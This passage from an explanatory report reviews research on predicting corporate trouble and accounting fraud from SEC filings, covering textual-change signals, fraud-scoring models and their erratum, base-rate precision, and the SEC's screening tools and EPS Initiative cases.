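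The tone of the new text mattered too. The researchers classified 86% of changes as negative, and the remaining 14% predicted higher returns. They suggest that lawsuits partly explain the imbalance, because shareholders have mostly sued companies for leaving out bad news. *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"* splits the sample by the tone of the altered passages. When similarity was measured by the Jaccard score, the portfolio earned 54 basis points a month where the tone was more negative than the median, and a statistically insignificant 11 where it was more positive. A similarity score alone is therefore an incomplete warning sign, since a new contract and a new investigation can lower it equally.

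Companies that changed their text more also had lower operating income, net income and sales two quarters later. The link was clear for three of the four measures of change, but weaker for the cosine measure, where the result for net income was not statistically significant. The same companies later reported more events on Form 8-K, and they missed earnings expectations and went bankrupt more often, although the researchers also describe this evidence as suggestive. These outcomes are better evidence than share returns of whether a regulator could use the method, because they do not depend on investors having been slow to react. If every trader noticed the changes within minutes, the portfolio would earn nothing, but the changes could still predict bankruptcies just as well.

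### Where the 188 basis points come from

The abstract of the *Journal of Finance* version of Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) mentions only a much larger return, of up to 188 basis points a month, or over 22% a year. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* (2018), a summary of the working paper, gives both figures and attributes the larger one to changes in the risk factors section. That return comes from a portfolio built by ranking companies on the Jaccard score for that section alone and putting the same amount of money into each share, whatever the company's size. The table shows how the abnormal return varies with these choices. All the returns in it are based on the Jaccard score and adjusted for five standard risk factors.

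| Text compared | Years | Equal weights (basis points a month) | Weighted by company size (basis points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 1995–2014 | 42 | 46 |
| Risk factors only | 1995–2014 | 188 | 156 |
| Risk factors only | 2003–2014 | 111 | 101 |

Few companies had a separate risk section before 2005, so the early portfolios probably held few stocks, and a handful of extreme returns could have moved the average. Almost all companies must now write the section, so the figures for 2003 to 2014 are a better guide to what it reveals today. The equal-weighted result for the risk section is not statistically significant in either period when the cosine score replaces the Jaccard score.

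The 188 figure is also the highest of 120 estimates, which cover five sections, four similarity measures, two weightings and three ways of calculating the return. The highest of many noisy estimates is usually partly due to luck. The finding that changes in risk factors predict poor returns is more secure than any particular estimate of the effect's size. The range of 34 to 58 for whole reports, which all four measures support, is a fairer summary of the study than the 188.

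### Who missed the news

Cohen and colleagues argue that investors failed to compare the texts. Companies print last year's financial figures beside this year's, but they don't do the same with the text. The researchers cite an estimate by Loughran and McDonald that investors downloaded the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times right after it came out, though some would have read it through services such as Bloomberg.

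To test whether inattention caused the delay, the researchers obtained the SEC's download records through a freedom-of-information request. The records give the time of each download and the computer's partly masked address. After removing bulk downloads by robots, the researchers calculated the proportion of readers who had fetched both this year's report and last year's. If inattention was the cause, prices should have reacted sooner where more readers had both texts. Among the companies with the most changes, shares with such readers fell by about 0.19% in the first three days, and the others by 0.02%. Later returns were also less predictable where more readers had fetched both reports, but this result was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two of the four measures.

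A second test separated the filings that contained explicit comparisons, about a third of the total, from the rest. An example is "compared to last year" close to a word like "sales" or "earnings". The portfolio earned a statistically insignificant 9 basis points a month among filings with such comparisons, against 53 among those without. Because readers choose which companies to check, and companies choose whether to spell out comparisons, the groups in both tests may differ in other ways that affect how fast prices adjust.

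Some rival explanations for the lower returns fit the evidence poorly. Mergers and restructurings force companies to rewrite their reports, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded companies with such events. Higher risk should bring higher average returns as compensation, but the companies that rewrote most earned lower ones. Shorting their shares did not look unusually expensive either. These companies were larger on average than those that changed least ($3.5 billion against $2.5 billion), and the fees for borrowing their shares were about the same.

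*Attentive Options Traders* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger alternative, in which some investors noticed the changes at once and acted on them in the options market. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so traders who expect a fall buy puts and drive up their cost. The study covered 4,604 companies with traded options from 1996 to 2017. It tracked the cost of puts that pay off only after a sizeable fall, relative to that of ordinary call options, which give the right to buy. It measured both by implied volatility, the amount of future share-price movement that would justify an option's price.

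After the 10-K came out, this gap widened for companies with the most changes and narrowed for those with the fewest. The difference between the two groups was 0.30 to 0.36 percentage points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.1 points across all companies. It lasted about seven weeks and appeared only where the altered text contained many negative words. A similar jump two weeks before the filing disappeared once the researchers excluded companies that had announced earnings in those two weeks, so most of the reaction seems to follow the report.

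If options traders read the changes promptly, the slow response in share prices needs a different explanation. Cheng and colleagues point to limits on arbitrage, the trading that normally brings prices in two markets into line. Many options trade rarely and cost a lot to buy and sell, so dealers in the shares may learn little from option prices. In shares with traded options, the portfolio based on textual changes earned 46 to 58 basis points a month. In similar shares without options, its return was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that informed investors traded the shares without options directly and corrected their prices sooner. That inference is fragile, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another do not show that the groups differ.

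Cheng and colleagues found no significant return from textual changes among the larger half of companies with options, or among members of the S&P 500 index. In the smaller half, the return was about 60 basis points a month. This is the more damaging finding for the original account, because Cohen and colleagues had presented inattention as a feature of the whole market. Both teams agree that the altered text contained bad news and that share prices were slow to reflect it, but the delay may be confined to companies that fewer professionals watch.

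Option prices also helped separate important changes from trivial ones. Companies that combined many changes with a large rise in the cost of puts did 6% to 7% worse over the next year than companies with few changes and a small rise. A large number of changes without that rise predicted little. Rewriting a report is evidently a noisy signal that is more useful when an independent source of information confirms it.

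### Comparing risk by risk

In *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, Lyle, Riedl and Siano used the descriptive headings that the SEC requires for each risk factor to identify which risks were new, which a score for a whole section cannot do. Their program extracted the headings from 10-Ks filed between 2006 and 2019 and searched the previous year's report for a close match to each one. They counted a heading with no match as an added risk and an old heading with no successor as a deleted one.

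Their finding, described earlier, that greater changes go with a lower variance risk premium comes from comparing the fifth of companies with the most added and deleted risks with the fifth that had the fewest, after pairing companies that were otherwise similar. The link disappeared when the researchers replaced the count of added and deleted risks with a measure of how much the section's text had changed overall. Word counts of risk language showed no significant link either. For this outcome, at least, whether a company had added a risk was more informative than the percentage of words it had rewritten.

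The method gives a reader a short list of new headings to act on for each company. But it treats similar headings as the same risk. If the toy maker's sentence were a heading, the program would match "We may face claims over product safety" to "We face claims over product safety" and record no change. A language model can now make a more exact comparison by aligning the old and new versions of each risk factor and examining the words that differ.

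### Whether the effect has lasted

Investors who exploit a trading pattern once it is public tend to remove it. The filings in *Lazy Prices* end in 2014 and those in *Attentive Options Traders* end in 2017. *Lazy Prices* first circulated in 2018, so neither paper can show whether the effect survived publication or the arrival of language models that can compare two annual reports in seconds. There is reason to expect a decline, because the delay was already smaller where more readers compared the texts.

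Other trading signals suggest how large a decline might be. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) selected the accounting-ratio strategies that had performed best between 1963 and 2010 and tracked their returns to 2022. Strategies based on changes in long-term debt kept about a quarter of their earlier average return, and those based on changes in inventories kept just under half. Returns would have shrunk somewhat even if nobody had traded on the strategies, because strategies chosen for past success include some that were lucky. The comparison is loose because accounting ratios, unlike textual changes, have been easy to compute for decades.

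The measure may also distinguish between companies less well than it once did. Cheng and colleagues found that cosine scores rose steadily over their sample period, as Brown and Tucker had found for earlier years. The median reached 0.988, and four-fifths of the scores lay between 0.924 and 0.998. Part of the rise probably reflects length, since an extra paragraph changes the word counts of a long report less than those of a short one. When scores are this close together, small differences in wording or in how the software cleans the files can move a company from one quintile to another.

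Newer studies use language models to read the filings directly. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the management's discussion from 45,964 quarterly reports filed between 2001 and 2024 and asked for a score from −1 to 1 for the expected share-price response. They then measured how well the scores ranked companies by abnormal return, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Given only the text, Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models tested, reached 0.07 for the filing day and 0.03 for the day after. The filing-day result overstates the model's predictive ability because that day's returns include price movements from before the report appeared.

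These effects are small, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the best current systems could extract. The models also received each report without the previous year's version. Like human readers, they did better when given a comparison. Telling them how the company's sales, profits and debts ranked among those of other companies that filed on the same day improved the average score by about 0.01, a modest gain but the most consistent in the study.

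### When the reader already knows the ending

Tests of language models on old filings are prone to look-ahead bias, in which a prediction draws on information that nobody had at the time. If a model's training data runs to 2024, it probably includes accounts of the Colleague recall. When that model predicts trouble from Baxter's February 2010 report, the prediction may reflect those accounts instead of the change in wording. Word counts avoid this problem, because a Jaccard score computed today from that report and the previous year's is the same number an investor would have obtained in 2010.

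One remedy is to hide the company's identity. In one check, Wang and colleagues replaced company names, ticker symbols, dates and years with placeholders and left all other words and numbers in place. This makes the company harder to recognize, but a passage about Colleague infusion pumps still points to Baxter, and an unusual revenue figure can identify a company almost as well as its name. Masking can also remove facts that a reader in 2010 would legitimately have used, so a lower score after masking does not prove that the model had relied on memorized information.

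Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model only on filings that appeared after its training data ended. That leaves a year or two of reports, enough to study price movements over a few days but too few to study bankruptcies. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough remedy, which is to train separate models on text that existed by a given date, so that researchers can analyze a 2010 filing with a model trained on no later text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) extends the idea to models that follow written instructions. Models limited to earlier text will probably read less well, because much less digital text was available then.

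The bias matters much more when testing a tool than when using it. When a regulator runs a model on this week's filing, the training data can't include what happens next. But an inflated score on past cases could lead the regulator to trust the tool too much.

### What the comparison needs

All these results depend on large samples. A return of half a percentage point a month, for example, can be detected only by averaging over hundreds of companies and many years. The researchers also needed an outcome that someone else had recorded for every company, such as a share price, reported earnings or a bankruptcy. Without one, they could have ranked companies by how much they rewrote, but they could not have tested whether rewriting was related to what happened to the companies afterwards.

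A stable format matters most when the comparison concerns a single section. The SEC prescribes a fixed list of items, but companies labelled the sections inconsistently, so Cohen and colleagues had to run their program over the filings many times as each pass turned up new exceptions. If a company moves a paragraph from one section to another, a section-level score will count the move as a deletion and an addition, even if the substance is unchanged.

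Versions must also appear at regular intervals, so that every company has had the same time to make changes. AI developers revise their safety frameworks on less uniform schedules, which a later section examines, and company reports may become less regular too. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Three-quarters of the documents in *Lazy Prices* were quarterly reports, and portfolios built from those alone earned significant abnormal returns.

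The method would still work with annual reports, since portfolios that used only 10-Ks showed the same pattern. But bad news that now appears in a first-quarter report could be delayed until the half-year report, and companies on different schedules would be harder to rank. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Enhancements to Registered Offering Framework and Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes another SEC proposal from the same month, which would fit disclosure duties more closely to a company's size and maturity. If smaller companies may then leave out more, investors will lose information in the part of the market where Cheng and colleagues found changes in wording most informative.

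## Fraud prediction models tested on past enforcement cases

To build a fraud prediction model, researchers collect the reports of companies that the SEC has sanctioned for false accounts and train a statistical model to tell them from other companies' reports. They then test whether the model ranks later offenders near the top of a list. These models are trained to predict fraud directly, whereas a change in wording is only an indirect sign of it, because companies also rewrite their annual reports because of lawsuits, mergers or new management.

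### Training on old cases, testing on later ones

Most researchers identify offenders from the SEC's Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which describe a company's accounting violations and usually the years they affected. They label an annual report as misstated if a release covers that year and treat all other reports as accurate. In *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, Walker (2021) counted 939 misstated reports among 112,113 from 1980 to 2012, or 0.84%. The method needs an enforcement record of this size, and no comparable record exists yet for AI developers.

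A flexible model can memorise the cases it learns from, so researchers need to test it on later ones. To predict misstatements in 2003, for example, a researcher trains the model on earlier reports, scores the 2003 reports and counts how many of the top-ranked companies the SEC sanctioned for that year. The researcher then repeats the test for 2004.

A model's training data has to end well before the test year, because the SEC takes time to investigate. Walker found a median of four years between the misstated year and the SEC's release, for releases issued after 1999. A model that scores 2003 reports should therefore learn only from cases up to about 1999. With a shorter gap, the training data would include labels that investigators did not have at the time.

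One common measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen misstated report higher than a randomly chosen accurate one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC depends on how the model ranks every company, including thousands that nobody would investigate. An investigator with time for forty cases cares more about precision, the share of flagged companies that turn out to be offenders.

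### Scores built from financial ratios

Messod Beneish's M-score (1999) was the first model to combine several financial ratios to detect accounting manipulation. Most of its eight ratios compare one year's accounts with the previous year's. One rises when customers' unpaid bills grow faster than sales, which can happen when a company books fake sales. Beneish set the ratios' weights with a probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, on a small sample of manipulators matched with other companies. The score is still in the Chartered Financial Analyst curriculum.

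Patricia Dechow and co-authors drew on many more cases, going back to the early 1980s, for their F-score (2011). It has seven inputs:

- accruals, broadly the profit that has not yet arrived as cash
- the change in customers' unpaid bills
- the change in inventories
- the share of assets that are neither cash nor property and equipment
- the change in cash sales
- the change in return on assets
- whether the company issued shares or debt that year

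A logistic regression gives each input a weight *b* and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇))

The F-score is p divided by the average rate of misstatement. A company with a score of 1 has average risk, and one with a score of 2 has twice the average risk.

Walker tested both scores and seven other methods on reports from 1993 to 2012. The SEC had sanctioned companies for 825 of these reports. The table shows how many of those 825 each method ranked in its top 1% (about 770 reports) and top 10% (about 7,630).

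| Method | Misstated reports in top 1% | Misstated reports in top 10% | Precision in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 8 | 83 | 1.1% |
| M-score | 18 | 123 | 1.6% |
| Sales growth over four years | 14 | 175 | 2.3% |
| F-score | 27 | 180 | 2.4% |

The M-score beat random choice by a statistically significant margin only in the first decade, and only in the top 10%. The F-score had an advantage because Dechow and co-authors had set its weights on data that overlapped with the test years. But Walker also re-estimated the weights on its seven inputs every year using only earlier cases, and that version found almost as many offenders, with 26 in the top 1% and 162 in the top 10%.

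In the top 10%, ranking companies by sales growth alone found nearly as many offenders as the F-score did. Managers may be tempted to hide a slowdown after fast growth, or the growth itself may come from invented sales. In either case, much of what the more elaborate models detect in that range may be growth. Sales growth did much worse in the top 1%, where it found only one misstated report after 2002.

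### The ensemble model and its erratum

In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) replaced the regression with an ensemble, a large set of simple decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote. Each tree sorts companies by a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether inventories exceed a certain sum. Each new tree gives more weight to the reports that earlier trees got wrong, and is trained on a sample that leaves out most honest reports so that they do not swamp the rare frauds. The inputs were 28 raw figures, such as total assets, inventories and the year-end share price, whereas earlier researchers had mostly used ratios chosen by experts.

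The test years were 2003 to 2008, and one of the benchmarks was a logistic regression similar to the F-score. Besides the AUC, the researchers used a measure from web search that gives a ranking a higher score when correct answers are near the top. An offender at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the total for a perfect ranking. If a list of ten companies has offenders in second, fourth and fifth place, they add 0.63 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 1.45 points. In the first three places they would have added 2.13, so the list scores 1.45/2.13 = 0.68.

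The ensemble scored 75% higher than the older model by this measure. In the top 1% of the ranking, the ensemble found 16 misstated reports and the older model found nine, for precision of 4.5% and 2.6% respectively.

In *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, Walker (2021) reran the published code and data and questioned how they handled frauds that last several years. Walker's example is the car-parts maker Delphi, which the SEC sanctioned in 2006 for misstatements from 2000 to 2004. If the model is trained on Delphi's 2001 report as a fraud, it may flag the 2003 report because it has learned to identify the company, which would be little evidence that it could detect a new offender. Bao and colleagues had foreseen this problem and reported in their article that when a fraud spanned the training and test years, they relabelled its training years as honest.

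The dataset did not always give a single fraud the same case number throughout. In 17 of the 413 cases, it lacked a year from the middle of the fraud because a figure was missing, and the years before and after the gap had different case numbers. The program therefore treated them as separate frauds and left the earlier years labelled as fraudulent. Ten of the 16 successes came from these 17 cases. When Walker restored the original case numbers, the ensemble found nine misstated reports and its precision fell to 2.5%, just below the older model's.

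Bao, Ke and colleagues, in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* (2021), defended their conclusions. By Walker's account, they objected that anyone who changes the training data must also readjust the number of trees, and they found ten misstated reports after doing so. In August 2022 they published an erratum in the original journal. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, sets the old and new results side by side:

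| | 2020 article | Erratum |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble's AUC | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| Compared with the older model | 7.9% higher | 7.7% higher |
| Ensemble's top-of-list score | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Compared with the older model | 75% higher | 13% lower |
| Misstated reports in top 1%, ensemble v. older model | 16 v. 9 | 10 v. 8 |

The ensemble still ranks the full list of companies better, but it no longer has the large lead at the top of the list that Bao and colleagues had presented as the more useful result for regulators. It finds two more offenders in six years, but its top-of-list score is worse, presumably because it places them lower. Gow notes that the erratum newly emphasizes 2003 to 2005, when the ensemble still leads on that score, although the original article's main test ran to 2008.

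The erratum attributes the problem to a "coding error". In *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, Walker (2022) replies that the program worked and the dataset was wrong. Walker also asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. The journal closed its inquiry in June 2023. According to Klein (2023), in *Journal of Accounting Research’s Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*, its reviewers concluded that the evidence did not definitively establish misconduct. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, complains that the inquiry never explained how the double case numbers arose.

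The corrected figures may slightly understate the ensemble's performance, because it was trained on data that labelled known frauds as honest. Leaving those years out would have been cleaner. However, both versions assume that a fraud becomes known within two years. According to Walker's dissertation, with a four-year gap and the original case numbers, the ensemble found only four misstated reports in its top 1% over the six years.

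Walker also built an ensemble with a newer algorithm and a long list of financial ratios. It found 27 misstated reports in the top 1%, as many as the F-score, and 190 in the top 10%. With the 28 raw figures instead, the same algorithm found only 143 in the top 10%, so the experts' ratios seem to contain information that the algorithm did not extract from the raw figures. *Is machine learning really effective in detecting corporate fraud?* (2025) compares machine learning with logistic regression for companies listed in China from 2007 to 2022.

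### What the words add to the numbers

Managers who falsify accounts try to make the figures look plausible, which is a reason to examine the text as well. Purda and Skillicorn (2015) trained a model to identify which words in annual and quarterly reports distinguished misstated reports from honest ones. According to the summary in *What Are You Saying?* (Brown, Crowley and Elliott, 2020), the resulting word list worked better than lists researchers had drawn up in advance and better than models based on financial figures. Counterintuitively, the truthful reports contained more negative and seemingly deceptive language.

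Hoberg and Lewis (2017) used a topic model to compare management's discussion at sanctioned companies with that of other companies in the same industry. According to Brown and colleagues, the sanctioned companies wrote more about their strong sales but gave fewer figures. They also wrote less about difficulties in raising cash, and their managers mentioned their own role in company strategy less often. The shortage of figures fits the idea that specific statements are harder to fake. However, Hoberg and Lewis set out to explain how offenders write and did not test whether the pattern would identify new ones.

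Brown and colleagues fitted topic models to 131,528 annual reports filed from 1994 to 2012, five years at a time, and measured how much of each report in the following year dealt with each topic. They compared three groups of inputs: 17 financial variables that extend the F-score, 20 measures of style such as sentence length and tone, and the topics. In predicting which reports led to SEC sanctions, the financial variables alone had an AUC of 0.708 and the topics alone 0.680, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two combined reached 0.742.

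The researchers repeated the test with labels drawn from restatements, in which companies correct their published accounts, and with labels drawn from amended 10-Ks that mentioned fraud or an investigation. The table shows the results of adding topics to a model that already had the financial and style variables.

| Source of labels | Misstated reports in test years | AUC without topics | AUC with topics | Found in top 5% without topics | Found in top 5% with topics |
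|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement releases | 419 | 0.719 | 0.752 | 70 | 96 |
| Restatements | 234 | 0.606 | 0.635 | 17 | 24 |
| Amended 10-Ks | 648 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 98 | 105 |

The 59% improvement reported in the abstract comes from the first row, where the average share of each year's offenders that the model found in the top 5% rose from 14% to 22%. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the database of releases had no dates and the researchers had to assume that every case in the training years was already public. For the other two sources, they could exclude cases that were not yet public. The same calculation gives improvements of 50% for restatements, though this amounted to only seven more reports, and 6% for amended 10-Ks.

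Companies with misstatements in both the training and the test years also affected the result. Without these companies, only 134 of the 419 sanctioned reports remained. Adding topics then no longer helped in the top 5%, where the model found 24 misstated reports with topics and 26 without. It still helped slightly in the top 10%, where the model found 44 with topics and 40 without. These numbers are too small to show that text adds nothing, but they suggest that part of the original gain came from recognising companies that were already in the training data.

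Zale Corporation, an American jewellery chain known as Zales, illustrates both the appeal of the method and this difficulty. From 2004 to 2009 it improperly recorded television advertising costs as assets, which delayed their effect on profit. *Predicting intentional accounting misreporting* (Lee, 2020) reports that "advertising" or "advertisement" appeared 17 times in its 10-K for the year to July 2008 and 41 times in the next, by which time the SEC was already investigating. The model's scores rose much earlier, placing Zales at or above the 97th percentile in every year of the fraud except the first, and passages on advertising and marketing contributed most to them.

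An auditor who saw that score in 2005 might have looked at how Zales treated its advertising costs. But if the test treated all sanctions as already known, the model that scored the 2005 report may have learned from the 2004 report that Zales was an offender. Brown and colleagues write that no single case spans their training and test years, which is hard to reconcile with the Zales enforcement action, which covers 2004 to 2009.

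The topics can also be hard to interpret. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the model relied heavily on how much the 10-K discussed rising income. In the report filed in 1999, Enron discussed this more than almost any other company in its industry. In the next report, it discussed this less than almost any other, and the model ranked that report as even more suspicious. Saying little about soaring profits may well be a warning sign, as the researchers suggest, but an investigator would need to know which of the two opposite patterns had led the model to flag the filing.

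A language model could identify a suspicious passage and explain why it was flagged, which a list of topic percentages cannot do. But famous old cases such as Enron are a poor test because of look-ahead bias, since the model's training data already include the outcome, and new cases arrive slowly. If the SEC still takes about four years to bring a case, a model whose training data end in 2026 could not be tested on a reasonable number of new cases before about 2030.

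### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1% of 4,000 companies misstate their accounts, and that a model catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the honest ones. Of the 40 offenders, it catches 28. Of the 3,960 honest companies, it flags 396. Only 28 of the 424 flags are right, or 6.6%. The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is

precision = (r × c) / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

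where r is the share of companies that misstate their accounts, c the share of those that the model catches, and f the share of honest companies that it flags.

The same model would look excellent on a sample with equal numbers of offenders and honest companies, a common design in early studies. With 2,000 of each, it would flag 1,400 offenders and 200 honest companies, for a precision of 87.5%. Overall accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. If about 1% of 4,000 companies are offenders, a program that never flags any company is right about 99% of the time but finds no fraud.

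The example also overstates the model's accuracy. With all three groups of inputs, Brown and colleagues' model placed 33% of sanctioned reports in the top 10%. At that rate, about 13 of the 400 companies flagged among the 4,000 would be offenders, or roughly 3%. Walker calculates that if one company in 200 were an offender, even a model that caught 95% of offenders and wrongly flagged only 5% of honest companies would be right about just 8.7% of the companies it flagged. That model would have an AUC of about 0.95, while the published models are mostly near 0.7.

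Whether a precision of 6.6% is useful depends on what follows a flag. A flagged company in the first example is still more than six times as likely to be an offender as one chosen at random. The 424 flags are manageable if each leads to an hour's reading by an accountant, but not if each leads to a full investigation. Walker reports that the short seller Carson Block, who looks for frauds to bet against them, told an interviewer that screens give "a lot of false positives". Missed frauds are expensive too. Brown and colleagues cite an estimate that investors lose $447 million over three days when a fraud that conventional models had missed comes to light.

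### Learning what the SEC caught

All these calculations count a company as honest if the SEC never sanctioned it. Some of the apparent false alarms must be frauds that nobody discovered, so true precision is probably higher than measured precision, by an unknown amount. The model also learns from the same incomplete record, which is a larger problem. If the SEC misses subtle frauds, the model has no examples of them and will tend to give them low scores. Testing it on later sanctions will not reveal this weakness, because subtle frauds are missing from those too.

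The SEC has too few staff to pursue every case, and its choices about which to pursue affect the models. Company size was one of the two largest contributors to Enron's score for the report filed in 1999. Brown and colleagues connect this with evidence that large companies attract more of the SEC's attention. A model that gives weight to size may be predicting which companies the SEC will investigate as much as which have committed fraud.

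Regulators' enforcement choices also change over time. Bao and colleagues ended their main test in 2008 because, they wrote, regulators reduced enforcement against accounting fraud from about 2009. Gow is harsher, concluding that a model is of no practical use if its target becomes too difficult to predict after 2008. A drop in sanctions can make a model look worse even if companies commit fraud as often as before, and a new enforcement priority can make weights fitted to older cases obsolete.

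Restatements and amended reports can also serve as labels. They avoid some of these biases by including cases the SEC never pursued, but they introduce others because they depend on the company admitting the problem and on how it describes it. Financial variables alone predicted sanctioned reports better than style measures alone (AUC of 0.708 against 0.649), while style measures did better on amended reports (0.663 against 0.589). A regulator therefore has to decide which kind of misconduct it wants to find before choosing a model.

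Most frauds come to light through people outside the SEC. Walker cites research by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), who found that employees, the media and industry regulators exposed most of the cases they studied, while auditors accounted for 10% and the SEC for 7%. These discoveries give a model examples of frauds that the SEC might not have found on its own. If the SEC chose its investigations mainly by a model's scores, new training data would increasingly come from companies that resembled those it had already caught.

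## What the SEC did with its screening tools

The SEC has been building its own screening tools since about 2012. Its speeches, audits and settled cases describe what staff used the tools for and name some of the companies caught. The agency has published almost nothing about how often the tools were wrong.

### The Accounting Quality Model

The Accounting Quality Model was the first of these tools to attract wide attention. Lewis (2012), then the agency's chief economist, described it in the speech *Risk Modeling at the SEC* as a way to find companies whose accounts "stick out from the pack". It concentrated on accruals, which are also an input to the F-score. Suppose a furniture maker reports a profit of $10 million but takes in only $4 million in cash. The other $6 million is accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for. Some accruals follow mechanically from accounting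 rules, but others depend on managers' judgement, for example about how many customers will never pay. A manager who needs a higher profit can make an optimistic estimate.

The traditional way to separate the two is the Jones model, which uses data from many companies to estimate how large a company's accruals should be:

accruals = a + b × (change in sales) + c × (property and equipment) + residual

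Researchers divide each amount by the company's total assets to make large and small companies comparable, and treat the residual as the part that managers chose. If the formula predicts $4 million of accruals for the furniture maker, the suspicious part is $2 million. But the residual also includes the effect of anything the formula leaves out, such as an honest change in the business.

Lewis's team tried to explain discretionary accruals directly by adding two kinds of factor to the model. "Risk indicators" were signs of manipulation, such as accounting choices that raised reported profit while tax choices lowered taxable income, heavy use of off-balance-sheet transactions, or a change of auditor. "Risk inducers" were motives for manipulation, such as a shrinking market share. The model then compared each company's estimated discretionary accruals with those of its peers. Like the academic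 fraud models, it needed data from thousands of companies that report the same items in the same way.

Lewis said the team had tested the model against past enforcement cases but gave no results. He warned in the speech that a poorly designed model would produce many false positives, which would burden both the companies and the staff who investigated them, and that a company could stand out because it used judgement in a creative but legal way. He also said the SEC had not built a model that could detect fraud.

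The press nicknamed the model RoboCop, and commentators reported that it would give every filing a risk score within a day of arrival. Lewis had not promised this in the speech, and had described the model as still "being designed".

### From one model to 230 measures

The SEC's screening tool stayed unfinished for some time. In July 2013 the agency created a task force on financial reporting and a centre for risk analytics, and Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s renewed focus on accounting fraud* describes both as drawing on tools still in development. When the SEC set up an Office of Risk Assessment in September 2014, it said in a statement carried by Private Banker International that economists were still working with enforcement and filing-review staff on "developing a tool" to identify irregularities in financial reports.

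By January 2016 staff were using a successor, the Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment programme (CIRA). The head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, presented it to company directors in his *Directors Forum 2016 Keynote Address* (2016), and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) told clients that it let staff compare a company with its peers. Bauguess, the SEC's deputy chief economist, said in his October 2016 speech *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?* that CIRA grew out of the Accounting Quality Model. Its dashboard showed more than 230 measures, including signs of artificially smooth earnings, auditor activity and tax treatment. Fleming explained in *Improving Disclosure with Smart Data* (2016) that the figures came from the machine-readable tags in companies' filings.

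A dashboard of this kind suits an investigator who already has a company in mind. Bauguess gave the example of an investigator who receives a tip about a company and can check at once whether its figures fit the accusation. In the previous section's worked example, only 6.6% of the model's flags were correct, because so few companies were offenders. If one tip in five is accurate, and the same model's errors are unrelated to the tips, 64% of the accused companies that it also flags are offenders. The percentage is higher because offenders are more common among accused companies than among all companies.

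CIRA analyzed numbers, and the SEC developed separate tools for text. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017) describes an early experiment in which staff counted how often companies mentioned credit default swaps. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, and they played a part in the 2008 financial crisis. Three banks mentioned them in 1998 and more than 100 companies did by 2004, but the big increase came only in 2009, when the crisis was already under way. An earlier increase would have helped only if someone had already known to search for the term. The staff therefore turned to topic models, which don't need a list of words. By 2016 they were also measuring the tone of filings and training software to link topics and tone to the results of past examinations and enforcement actions.

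Bauguess also gave the only accuracy figure in these speeches. In tests on past data, a program that read investment advisers' filings was "five times better than random" at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. On the simplest reading, if 1% of all filings merit a referral, 5% of the filings the program flags will. Bauguess did not say what share of filings merit a referral, and he acknowledged that the program raised false alarms. The figure also doesn't carry over to company filings. The SEC examines investment advisers on site, so it could train the program on examiners' findings, including cases where they found nothing wrong. It has no equivalent record for most of the companies that file annual reports.

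### A narrower test

The SEC used its Earnings Per Share (EPS) Initiative to look for one kind of misconduct. Earnings per share are a company's profit divided by its number of shares, usually rounded to the nearest cent, and investors compare the result with the average of analysts' forecasts. Suppose a company with 100 million shares earns $15.4 million in a quarter, or 15.4 cents a share, which rounds down to 15. If analysts expected 16, the company has missed by a cent. Another $100,000 of profit, less than 1% more, would bring it to 15.5 cents, which rounds up to 16.

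Such adjustments leave a pattern in the digits of companies' earnings per share. In 2009 Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, and Nadya Malenko reported that when American companies' earnings per share were calculated to a tenth of a cent, the last digit was a 4 less often than expected by chance. The SEC has described its method only in general terms. In a statement quoted in Intelligize's *Three Things to Know Before You Write Your Next Earnings Release*, it said that the initiative "utilizes risk-based data analytics" to uncover violations caused by earnings management, among other things.

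Strategic Finance's *The SEC's EPS Initiative* identifies the September 2020 settlements with Interface and Fulton Financial as the initiative's first charges. The SEC later charged at least two more companies.

| Company | Settled | What the SEC found | Company's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface, a carpet maker | 2020 | Manual accounting entries without support raised profit in several quarters of 2015 and 2016, often when internal forecasts pointed to a miss | $5 million |
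| Fulton Financial, a bank | 2020 | An allowance against mortgage-servicing rights did not follow the bank's stated method; reversing it in 2017 added a cent per share in a quarter that would have fallen short | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group, a cleaning and catering contractor | 2021 | The company failed to record the cost of settling lawsuits when it should have, and so met forecasts | $6 million |
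| Rollins, a pest-control company | 2022 | Cuts to reserves without support in two quarters let it round earnings up to the next cent | $8 million |

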